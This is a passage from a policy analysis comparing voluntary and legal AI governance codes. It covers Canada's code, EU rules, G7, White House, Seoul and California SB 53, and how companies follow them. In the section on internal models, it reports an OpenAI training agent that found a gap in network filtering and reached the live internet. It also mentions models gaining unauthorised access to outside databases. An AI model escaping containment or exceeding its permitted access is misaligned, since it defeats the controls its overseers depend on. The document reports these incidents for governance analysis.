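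As with the code for general-purpose models, a signatory can cite the code to show that it complies, while a company that uses other methods has to convince the authorities that they are adequate. But following the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, with 103 signed up to the section for providers and 219 to the section for deployers. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Midjourney or Stability AI. xAI still has a legal duty to mark its output in Europe, though not in Canada.

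Deployers have a narrower duty. They must label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. The picture editor's newspaper would have to label a realistic AI image of the bridge used to illustrate a story. It would not have to label an AI-written article about the bridge if a person had reviewed the article and the newspaper took editorial responsibility for it. A deepfake can show people who don't exist. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means* (2026) describes the test as whether a reasonable viewer might think the subject could be real. An image of a dragon on the bridge would therefore need no visible label, although the generator would still have to mark the file.

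### Would labels on everything inform anybody?

ISED recommends that people know whenever AI shapes their experience of a product, and how. One objection is that AI will soon do this nearly all the time. Phones use it to sharpen photographs, and office software uses it to tidy up sentences. If all of these carried a label, people would stop noticing labels, much as they click through cookie notices. Meta had a similar problem when it labelled photographs that people had only retouched. Labels could even help forgers, who don't add them, if readers come to assume that unlabelled pictures are real.

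Machine-readable marks and visible labels don't have to cover the same content. People don't tire of watermarks they can't see, so generators can add them to everything. Visible labels can then be kept for cases where someone is likely to be misled, which is roughly how the European rules divide the two.

A generator is badly placed to identify deepfakes, because the same picture of a collapsed bridge could be for a disaster film or a fake news report. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that all nine systems with visible labels put them on every image, not just on deepfakes. They note that telling deepfakes from other images would take a separate classifier, which a small company might struggle to afford. A publisher knows how it is using a picture, so it makes sense to give the labelling duty to deployers. But a forger won't label the bridge picture, so a news editor who receives it will depend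 on a watermark that may not have survived.

Honest companies can reasonably decide what to disclose by asking whether the information would change what somebody does. Someone told that their email program had corrected a comma would carry on as before, but Quinn's customer might have asked to speak to a salesman before agreeing on a price.

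## Private, commercial and publicly available systems

Whether a business supplies a system is a separate question from whether the public can use it, though people often treat "private", "commercial" and "public" as three steps on one scale. A car dealership used a system called Quinn to buy cars, and anyone with the dealership's number could text Quinn for free, so Quinn was both commercial and publicly available.

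An in-house, or private, system is one that only the organisation running it uses, even if its output affects other people. A commercial system is one that a business supplies to others, whether to a few clients or to everyone. A publicly available system is one that the general public can use or download, whether free or paid.

| System | Does a business supply it to others? | Can the public use it? |
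|---|---|---|
| A bank's research assistant for its own analysts | No | No |
| A contract-checking tool that a firm sells to three banks | Yes | No |
| A chatbot that anyone can subscribe to | Yes | Yes |
| A model that a university lets anyone download for free | No | Yes |

An executive who assumes that "public" means "commercial" will misclassify some systems. A contract-checking tool might bring in millions of dollars a year without being public, and a university might earn nothing from a model that is fully public.

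That mistake would matter under Canada's code, which has extra measures for systems that organisations make "widely available for use", whether or not users pay for them.

### What public availability adds in Canada

The Government of Canada's August 2023 draft of the code did not distinguish between private and publicly available systems. It called for everyone who developed, deployed or operated a generative system to arrange internal and external audits before and after launch. It also called for developers and deployers to provide a free way to detect the system's output. An accounting firm with a memo-writing tool for its own staff would therefore have been expected to give the public a free way to detect the tool's memos.

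According to ISED's summary of the consultation, some participants contrasted ChatGPT with business systems that have limited users and uses, and some wanted the code to exclude systems designed for use within an organisation. Others warned that small firms would struggle with red-teaming and "multiple lines of defence", and that investors might hold this against them even though the code was voluntary.

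ISED compromised by keeping in-house systems in the code but applying fewer measures to them. The lawyers Hodgett, Ip and Safnuk (2023) noted this new division in *ISED's Voluntary Code of Conduct*, published a few days after the final code. Outside audits became a measure for publicly available systems only, while red-teaming still applies to every developer.

| | Developers | Managers |
|---|---|---|
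| All advanced generative systems | 12 measures | 5 measures |
| Systems available for public use | 16 measures | 6 measures |
| What public availability adds | Outside audits before release; published capabilities and limitations; a free detection method; a published description of training data and of steps taken against risks | An assessment of cyber risk, with proportionate protection |

An organisation that both builds and runs a system takes on both sets of measures. Some measures appear in both sets, so the total is 14 different measures for an in-house system and all 18 for a publicly available one.

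The firm that sells its tool to three banks otherwise makes the same commitments as the maker of a public chatbot, including assessing foreseeable harm, putting safeguards in place, trying to break the model and testing it for biased output. Three of the four extra measures for developers give the public information or a detector, and only the fourth, an audit, adds a check on the system itself.

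Some of the wording does not suit in-house systems well. Developers commit to testing for bias "prior to release", but a company that builds a tool for its own staff may never release it, which would leave the testing without a deadline. The sensible reading is that the first real use counts as release, and ISED could make this clear by writing "before first use".

The extra cyber-security measure for managers is also oddly placed. A florist whose public chatbot has access only to the shop's opening hours commits to a cyber-risk assessment, while a law firm whose in-house assistant can open every client's file does not, even though a break-in at the law firm would do far more damage. The assistant's developer has its own cyber measure, and ISED suggests that all managers consider cyber security when they assess harm, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, the sensitivity of the data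 would have been a better trigger than the number of people who can use the system.

The code doesn't define "widely available", and it's unclear whether even Quinn qualifies. The Government of Canada's introduction to the code gives customer-service tools as an example of adapted systems that "generally present a narrower range of risks", which suggests that the shorter list of measures applies. But ISED's guide applies the extra cyber measure to managers of "public-facing" systems, and anyone could text Quinn. That makes sense for cyber security, since anyone could also attack Quinn, but a third-party audit for every dealership's chatbot would be harder to justify.

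### Triggers in other codes and laws

Several participants in Canada's consultation wanted the code to apply mainly to "frontier" systems, meaning systems more capable than existing ones, to match the American commitments, but Canada chose a different criterion.

The American trigger changed within two months. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the July text, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best. When eight more companies signed in September, among them Cohere, IBM and Salesforce, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compared each new model with the signatory's own most advanced one instead. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out the two versions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

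Suppose the industry's best model scores 90 on a general test of ability, and a smaller company whose best model scores 60 builds one that scores 70. The September wording would cover the new model, but the July wording would not. If the smaller company instead released a cheap model that scored 55, neither version would cover it, even if a hundred million people used it. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted this gap within days of the July announcement and added that the commitments apparently left out narrow systems too.

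Most of the American commitments also depend on release. Companies promised red-teaming for "major public releases", reports on significant public releases, and watermarks or similar marks for content from publicly available systems. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy), but made no clear promise to test those models.

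The G7 code is for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", which it does not define. It covers every stage of a system's life, from design to use, and calls for tests at several points. Its list of dangers includes models that train other models, which can happen without any release. However, it calls for public reports only for "new significant releases". A developer following the code would therefore test an in-house model but would not have to publish anything about it.

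European law relies on the concept of "placing on the market", which comes from product regulation. A company places a general-purpose model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU as part of its business, even if it charges nothing. The European Commission's examples, listed by the law firm Freshfields, include providing the model through an API (a connection through which other companies' software can use the model), through an app, or as a copy on a customer's own computers. A developer that supplied its model to only three European banks would therefore have placed it on the market. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use also counts if it is essential for providing a product or service to others or if it affects people's rights.

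California has no voluntary code of this kind, but its frontier AI law, *California SB 53* (2025), deals directly with internal use. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from their own internal use of a model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that internal risk, normally every three months. Once they supply the model to a third party, they must also publish a report on it.

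New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026, the California governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The table assumes a model powerful enough for each set of rules to apply.

| Rules | Model that only its developer uses | Model supplied to three banks | Model that anyone can download |
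|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's code | 12 developer and 5 manager measures | The same | 16 developer measures; 6 for managers of public systems |
| White House, 2023 | Mainly protection of the weights | Mainly protection of the weights | Testing and public reports |
| G7 code | Testing and security | The same, plus a public report if the release is "significant" | The same, plus a public report if the release is "significant" |
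| EU rules | Disputed | Covered, if a bank is in the EU | Covered, with exemptions for some open-source models |
| California's law | Published framework; confidential summaries | The same, plus a published report | The same, plus a published report |

### An employer that screens its own applicants

ISED gives sorting résumés as an example of using AI for "internal business purposes". Suppose five recruiters at a retail chain use a generative tool to sort 20,000 résumés a year. The tool is very private because only the recruiters use it, but it affects 20,000 applicants who never do.

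A company's in-house generative tool for sorting CVs falls within Canada's code if it has general-purpose capabilities. The Government of Canada excludes generative tools designed for specific, low-risk jobs, but sorting CVs isn't low-risk, even though it is specific. As the system's manager, the company would have five measures to carry out.

None of the five would require the chain to tell applicants about the tool. The measure on identifying AI applies only to systems that people could mistake for humans, and applicants never converse with a CV sorter. The chain commits to monitoring for harm, including through feedback channels for third parties, but a rejected applicant who doesn't know the tool exists is unlikely to complain about it.

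How much the chain can find out about the tool's model depends on who else uses it, but the applicants' position is the same either way. If the tool runs on the model behind a public chatbot, and the model's developer has signed the code, the developer has promised to publish the model's capabilities and limitations. If a signatory vendor built the model only for employers, it has promised to give the chain guidance but not to publish anything.

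The Canadian Chamber of Commerce, a business association, argued in its *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* that the risks of generative AI depend on the use, so the code should concentrate on higher-risk applications. A private CV screener would then be subject to more measures than a public tool for writing birthday poems, which seems right. But the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what every customer will do with it, so a trigger based on use suits managers better than developers.

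The European rules partly adopt this approach. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, part of the preamble explaining the law's purpose, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential for serving outsiders and don't affect people's rights. A company that developed a general-purpose model and used it to choose its own staff would probably not qualify, because of the effect on people's rights. A typical retail chain doesn't develop models, so it would come under the Act's separate rules for recruitment tools instead.

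### Business-only access and open weights

A developer with few customers could still have many users. Suppose a developer sells access to its model only to businesses and has ten customers, one of which builds a homework app that two million pupils use. The developer might describe the model as private because the public cannot open accounts.

That reading would make the division nearly useless, because any developer could avoid four measures by selling through other companies. The pupils' questions reach the model, and it writes the essays they hand in. Whether a system is public should depend on who can use it, however many companies are involved.

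The app company probably counts as a developer too, so it would have to publish a description of training data it may never have seen. Only the model's developer knows what is in that data, which is another reason to count the model as public. The same applies to watermarks. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the apps they tested often lacked them, even where the underlying model's developer had one available.

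The European and Californian rules do not require counting a model's users. Supplying a model to one business through an API is enough to place it on the European market, and making it available to one third party for use is enough to "deploy" it in California.

A model with open weights, such as Meta's Llama, is easier to classify, because anyone can download and run it, so it is plainly available to the public. It is less clear who would carry out the managers' measures. Someone who runs the model on a laptop is its manager, but has almost certainly not signed the code and is unlikely to monitor their own use for harm. The developer can't restrict that person's use or recall the copy, so the measures taken before release, including the audit, are more important.

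A company can also build a private system on a public model, by downloading an open model and running it on its own servers for its own staff. Five measures would then apply to the company as the manager of an in-house system, and sixteen would apply to the model's developer.

The European Commission exempts providers of some free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. The exemptions apply only if the licence is genuinely free, the provider doesn't make money from the model, and the weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. None of these exemptions applies to models with systemic risk.

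Openness therefore adds four measures in Canada and can remove three duties in Europe. Both approaches have some logic, since the Canadian one reflects how many people could misuse the model and the European one gives credit for what outsiders can inspect. But outsiders can't read the training data from the weights, so the Commission was right to keep requiring a summary of that data.

### Restricted release

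In a restricted release, a developer supplies a model only to selected outside users, so the model is neither in-house nor publicly available. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use.

Under Canada's code, the developer of a model like this would have the same twelve measures to take as the developer of a tool used only in-house. Anthropic hasn't signed the code, so the example shows only how its wording would apply. A developer may restrict a model because it would be too dangerous for the public. Restriction is a strong safeguard, and a code shouldn't discourage it. But a model that dangerous also seems a good candidate for an outside audit, and the code includes an audit only for models that are released widely.

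The code also sets no number of customers above which a release counts as wide rather than restricted. Three banks are clearly too few, but three thousand companies might not be. One workable test is whether a stranger can get access by accepting standard terms and paying any fee. If the developer reviews each applicant, the release is restricted. By this test, a model that three thousand vetted hospitals use would still be restricted. That makes sense if the concern is deliberate misuse, since the developer knows every customer, but less sense if the concern is errors, which could affect millions of patients.

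Under California's law, supplying a frontier model to outsiders doesn't count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer therefore needn't publish a report before a security firm tests the model for dangerous abilities, but must publish one by the time a bank gets access to find flaws in the bank's own software. In its report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved.

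For powerful models, California's line is better than Canada's, although developers will face some awkward cases, such as a partner that uses a preview version for real work and sends back comments. California's line leads to a published report on a model that most people can't use, which is reasonable because a cyberattack carried out with the model's help can harm people who have never used it.

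The White House commitments of 2023 would do little about models supplied only to businesses. Their promises on testing and reporting concern public releases, so a developer could supply a powerful model to fifty large companies without those promises applying.

### Models that only their developer uses

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, gives this example in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* and notes a common view among AI researchers that a company's most capable models at any given time are often ones it hasn't released. Companies can use these unreleased models for office work, security reviews, or helping to design and train their successors.

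A signatory to Canada's code that used its best model only internally would have to follow fourteen measures, as both developer and manager. It would have to assess the model, test it with adversarial attacks and monitor its use. It would not have to commission an outside audit or publish anything about the model, so the public might not know the model existed.

Lawyers disagree about whether European law covers this case. Pistillo argues that it does. On this reading, the AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service, which includes supplying a system for their "own use in the Union". A bare model is not a system, but it becomes part of one when the company connects it to the tools and permissions that staff need to work with it. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market, so the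 duties for general-purpose models would apply.

The main obstacle is an exception for models and systems whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. A company might argue that the exception covers a model that helps design new models. Pistillo replies that the exception is narrow. A model that also helps the legal department has more than one purpose, and under the Act, research aimed at a product is different from scientific research.

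The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The tonnage limit can't be applied to AI models, but the comparison is helpful. A model that a few researchers study in isolation resembles a laboratory experiment, while one that writes code for thousands of engineers is closer to industrial production.

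Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses, but under its next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant duties. Pistillo's reading seems better for a very capable model used widely across a company, at least if some of that use is in Europe. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

California's law explicitly addresses internal use, but its category of "critical safety incidents" is narrow. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that got through a gap in a filter without deceiving or hurting anybody would probably not be covered.

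On 20 September 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an AI agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network filtering and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

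The model in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) was unreleased and still in training. The article describes it as an internal research model. The attack on Hugging Face that Apollo described also came before release. In October, OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. The announcement followed what *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) called "a series of incidents".

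To its credit, OpenAI published its own report on the September incident. The measures in Canada's code would not have required it to tell the public, even if OpenAI had signed the code.

### The case for lighter private duties

The argument for asking less of private systems is that they have fewer users, their owners control them better, and the public doesn't need information about systems it can't use. This is a good argument for most private systems. An accounting firm, for example, shouldn't have to pay for an outside audit of a tool that drafts memos.

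The number of users matters most for deliberate misuse. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use a model for fraud if they could. A tool with 300 users at three banks would have about a 3% chance of having at least one such user, while a public chatbot with ten million users would have about a thousand. But the number of users is a poor guide to how many people a system can harm by mistake. If the retail chain's tool, which has five users, wrongly rejected 2% of its 20,000 applicants, 400 people would lose a chance at a job.

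Private systems are also easier to control in ordinary cases. The chain knows who its recruiters are, can record every decision, and can switch the tool off immediately. None of this is possible with a model that strangers have already downloaded. But controlling who uses a model doesn't guarantee control over the model itself. OpenAI knew who was running its training and had restricted the agent's internet access, but the agent still got around the restriction. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Owners should rely less on employee-only access as their models become more capable.

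Restricting access also removes a check. Thousands of researchers, journalists and other users try to break a popular public model, and many of them publish what they find. Outsiders can test an in-house model only if the company gives them access. Yet Canada's code calls for outside audits only of publicly available systems, which outsiders can already test. A better rule would tie audits to a model's capabilities or the harm it could do, and tie published user information to public availability. Under that rule, the memo tool would need neither, while a frontier model used only by its developer would need an audit but no published user information.

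What information the public needs depends on what it is for. People don't need a consumer guide to a system they can't use, but the retail chain's applicants need to know that software sorts their CVs and how to ask for a person to look again. One sentence on the application form would tell them this without revealing anything of value to a competitor.

Trade secrecy is a more serious objection to disclosing details about powerful models. Some participants in Canada's consultation warned that disclosure could reveal intellectual property or expose companies to lawsuits. A company that hasn't yet launched a product has more to lose from this than one that has. But this is only an argument against public disclosure. Other participants suggested giving details of a system's design to a limited group of vetted researchers.

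California compromises by having developers report to officials in confidence. The summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. Developers may also redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The drawback is that the public has to trust the officials to understand what they read and act on it.

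Canada could add a similar measure to its code without asking companies to publish secrets, but it would have to name an office to receive the summaries, most obviously the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

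## Whether signatories do what they promised

A list of signatories doesn't show which companies follow a code, because signatories can ignore it and other companies can do everything it asks without signing. To judge a code's record, an outsider therefore needs to know about coverage (which organisations signed), adherence (what the signatories did) and disclosure (what anyone outside can see). These are easy to confuse, for instance by treating a long list of signatories as a success or a company's silence as proof that it broke its promises.

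### Who has signed

Canada's official list of signatories had 46 names in both March 2025 and June 2026. It includes research institutes such as Mila and the Vector Institute, payment companies such as Interac and Mastercard, the telecoms company TELUS and the chipmaker Intel. It still does not include any of the companies behind ChatGPT and the three other systems named in the code's frequently asked questions.

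The list gives only the signatories' names. It doesn't show when an organisation joined, whether it joined as a developer or a manager, or which of its systems it meant to cover. A reader therefore can't tell whether a bank on the list has promised five measures, because its staff use an assistant that another firm built, or all eighteen, because it built its own chatbot and opened it to the public.

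The government's page for the code carries no reports from signatories on what they have done, and none of the eighteen measures calls for one. Only the four transparency measures leave anything for an outsider to find, so a signatory could skip the harm assessment, the red-teaming and the audit without anyone outside noticing. The notice that a chatbot is an AI is the only one of the four that applies to in-house systems, and only staff would see it.

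Coverage of the international codes is easier to compare, because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tracks nine leading developers across three of them, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI.

| Company | Filed a G7 report | EU code for general-purpose models | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | Signed, framework published |
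| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | Signed, framework published |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Signed | Signed, framework published |
| Meta | No | Declined | Signed, framework published |
| xAI | No | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed, framework published |
| Mistral | No | Signed | Signed, no framework |
| Z.ai | No | No public position | Signed, no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No public position | Not signed |
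| DeepSeek | No | No public position | Not signed |

Whether a company signs a code is a poor guide to its conduct, as Mistral and Meta show. Mistral signed the whole European code and the Seoul commitments but has not published the risk framework it promised at Seoul. Meta refused to sign the European code but has published the framework it promised at Seoul.

### Scoring the White House commitments

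The most detailed test of adherence concerns the American commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, the eight that followed in September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.

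One commitment includes empowering "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. The White House didn't explain what empowering a team involves, so the researchers set their own criterion. A company earned the point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both.

Only Google and Inflection passed, because they had made trust and safety assessments part of the process before a model's launch and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools to block malicious users. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team and some of its work, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the team had any power. Amazon described training its employees on fairness and privacy, and Anthropic called safety work a key goal of the whole company. Neither company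 got the point, because neither statement was about a team's authority.

Another group of researchers could reasonably have scored the companies differently. Two members of the team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. Two people tossing coins would have agreed on about half, so this isn't especially high. All four researchers then discussed the disputed scores until they agreed. They attributed much of the initial disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

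The average score was 52%, according to the published abstract by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). Scores varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance for sound and pictures | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
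| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on the security of their model weights. (One version of the paper also gives an average of 23%, because a table there awards Palantir full marks, although the text counts Palantir among the eleven.)

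The 92% score for watermarks overstates compliance. Companies that make no audio or visual models passed automatically, which is how Anthropic got four of its 24 points. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, but they could earn points for joining a standards body. When Rijsbosch and colleagues audited image generators, they checked the images themselves and found watermarks in only 38% of systems. Without the watermark commitment, the overall average would fall to about 46%.

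The scoring was lenient in other ways too. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety because they all belonged to a consortium set up by an American government agency. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

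### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The September group had two months less to publish evidence, but both groups had more than fifteen months before the researchers stopped collecting it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. For the July group, the White House had invited the companies building the most advanced general models, whereas the September group included Adobe, which makes design software, and Scale AI, which supplies data to other developers.

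Wang and colleagues also report that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, scored higher than other companies, averaging 74% against 41%. This is almost the same as the previous finding, because the forum's six members were all July signatories. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, which is below the September average. With so few companies, it's impossible to tell whether signing early, belonging to the forum or being a large AI developer mattered most.

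Membership in the Frontier Model Forum also earned points directly. Amazon, for example, got credit for it on two indicators, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Those two indicators are worth about seven percentage points, so they explain only part of the 34-point gap.

### Silence as failure

The researchers gave a company zero on an indicator if they found no adequate public evidence for it. Yet only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could have kept its promise to guard against theft by its own staff and still scored zero because it hadn't made its safeguards public.

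Adobe's zero for internal red-teaming is an example of this problem. The researchers found evidence that Adobe red-teams Firefly, its image generator, but withheld the point because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Anyone who read only the scores might conclude that Adobe doesn't test its model at all.

Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, but argue that it is fair to judge them on what they disclose because they made the commitments very publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. Using only the companies' own publications also gives each company control over its score. On security, they concede that complete openness could help a thief, but point out that for every indicator, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

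This is a good defence of the study as a test of disclosure, but not as a test of adherence. How much we can infer from a company's silence depends on the promise. A reward for reporting flaws is useless if nobody knows about it, so a company that doesn't advertise one probably doesn't have one. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, and it seems fair to count this against them. Silence about insider threats is much weaker evidence of a broken promise, since a well-run security department has good reasons not to explain how it detects them.

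Companies' own accounts don't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues mention that in 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories how they had addressed each commitment, and six replied. Some companies have also published accounts. Salesforce, for example, cited its programme of rewards for finding software flaws but didn't specify that it covered the company's AI systems. Meta counted public releases about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave that point only for sharing information that a company hadn't already made public. Anthropic's web page was more useful because it lists each commitment next to the actions meant to fulfil it, so readers can at least check whether the two match.

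The study scored three signatories to Canada's code: IBM (53%), Salesforce (50%) and Cohere (43%). The scores are for American promises, but both codes include red-teaming. On red-teaming, the researchers gave Cohere one point out of three and IBM and Salesforce none. However, IBM earned a point for reporting the results of adversarial testing, which is another name for red-teaming. Its zero is therefore poor evidence that it breached the Canadian measure, which doesn't require a company to publish its tests or cover any particular list of risks.

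The evidence is also nearly two years old. A company may have improved since the end of 2024, or stopped doing something that earned it a point.

### What companies write about themselves

The G7 countries tried to address companies' silence differently, by asking them to fill in a questionnaire. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 organisations' reports, which appeared in April 2025. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published that September, analysed submissions from 20 organisations. The OECD later counted 25 reports for the first round.

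The findings were mostly encouraging. The OECD (2025) reported that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to assess and reduce risk, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand a model's behaviour. Larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information with clients in their contracts, according to MLex's summary of the analysis, *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). A small firm that shares information only in client contracts could be following the G7 code closely while disclosing almost nothing to the public.

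These organisations chose to report, so they don't represent the industry. A company that had done no testing would have had little reason to file a report. Six of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's table are based in G7 countries, and only three of those six had filed a report by June 2026.

The reports were also hard to compare. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) described wide variation between them, partly because the questionnaire had little structure. If one company writes a paragraph about red-teaming and another writes three pages, the second may have tested more or may only have described its testing at greater length. The OECD does not determine which is true. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD lists participants under the process's brand but does not regard this as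 an endorsement or certification.

Still, self-written answers can be useful. An employee who knows that an answer is false can contradict it, and a journalist can compare it with last year's. The OECD encourages participants to update their reports annually, which would make it easier to spot a practice that had disappeared. Writing the answers may also help the company. Japan, which started the G7 process, publishes feedback from participants, and *Reporting Framework*, from its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, mentions better internal coordination as one benefit. This is plausible, since whoever writes the answers has to ask the security team and the lawyers what they do.

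The Future of Life Institute's survey for its safety index asked companies about reporting serious incidents to governments. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. An unflattering answer like this is more believable than a flattering one, because a company has little reason to invent it. It is also odd, since OpenAI had signed the European code, whose safety chapter sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI may have been describing only its own policy, but without its answer readers would not have known to ask about the discrepancy.

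The revised 2026 questionnaire includes tick-boxes, which should make answers easier to compare. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the next review will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026. It could reveal more than the first if it follows the same organisations over time, and especially if it names those that did not report again.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a risk framework is one of the easiest to check in any of the codes, because it only requires finding out whether the document exists.

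Seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had signed, and five of those seven had published a framework by June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu) still had not published one two years after promising to. The index did not cover the other nine original signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung and Cohere, so five out of seven does not describe the whole group.

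Anthropic told the institute that it had put most of its framework into practice. The index also describes Meta's framework as mostly in practice, and lists those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress.

The promise to stop at an intolerable level of risk is harder to check. The index's reviewers found that the published thresholds were rarely numerical, so an outsider can't easily tell when a company has crossed one. They also found weaknesses in how companies decide whether to stop. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group. Google DeepMind has not made clear which internal body could stop a launch independently of its executives. xAI has no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment.

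Suppose a framework states that a model is too dangerous to release if it gives "significant" help to someone making a biological weapon. If a test shows that the model makes novices somewhat better at a few of the steps, the company can decide that the help isn't significant and release the model. It would have kept its promise as it understood it, and critics would have no clear standard for showing otherwise. A numerical limit would help, such as a maximum rise in the share of novices who complete a given task, although the company would still choose the number and the task.

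### The July 2026 review

In July 2026, several news organisations reported that AI companies had weakened their safety commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) attributed this finding to a "third-party review", which was the summer edition of the same AI Safety Index.

To produce it, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to protection for whistleblowers. Most of the evidence came from public sources, including company documents, test results and news reports. The institute also sent the nine companies a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts'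 grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Four companies' grades fell from the previous edition, and only Meta's rose. Small changes don't mean much, though, because the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new member had joined the panel.

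The headlines came from the review's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises in their frameworks to pause if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival doesn't apply similar ones. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

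One argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over what happens next. But if all four companies attach the same condition, each can use the other three to justify carrying on. A promise to pause matters most when stopping is expensive, which is also when a competitor is likely to be close behind.

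The companies made these promises in their own frameworks, which they can rewrite, so the changes don't automatically breach a government's code. But the changes are hard to reconcile with what the companies promised in Seoul, which was not to go ahead with a model whose risk they couldn't keep below their own limit, regardless of what their rivals did. A company would clearly breach that promise if it developed or deployed such a model, and the review doesn't establish that any of them has. A company that has weakened its wording may also still stop, as OpenAI's pause in September 2026 showed.

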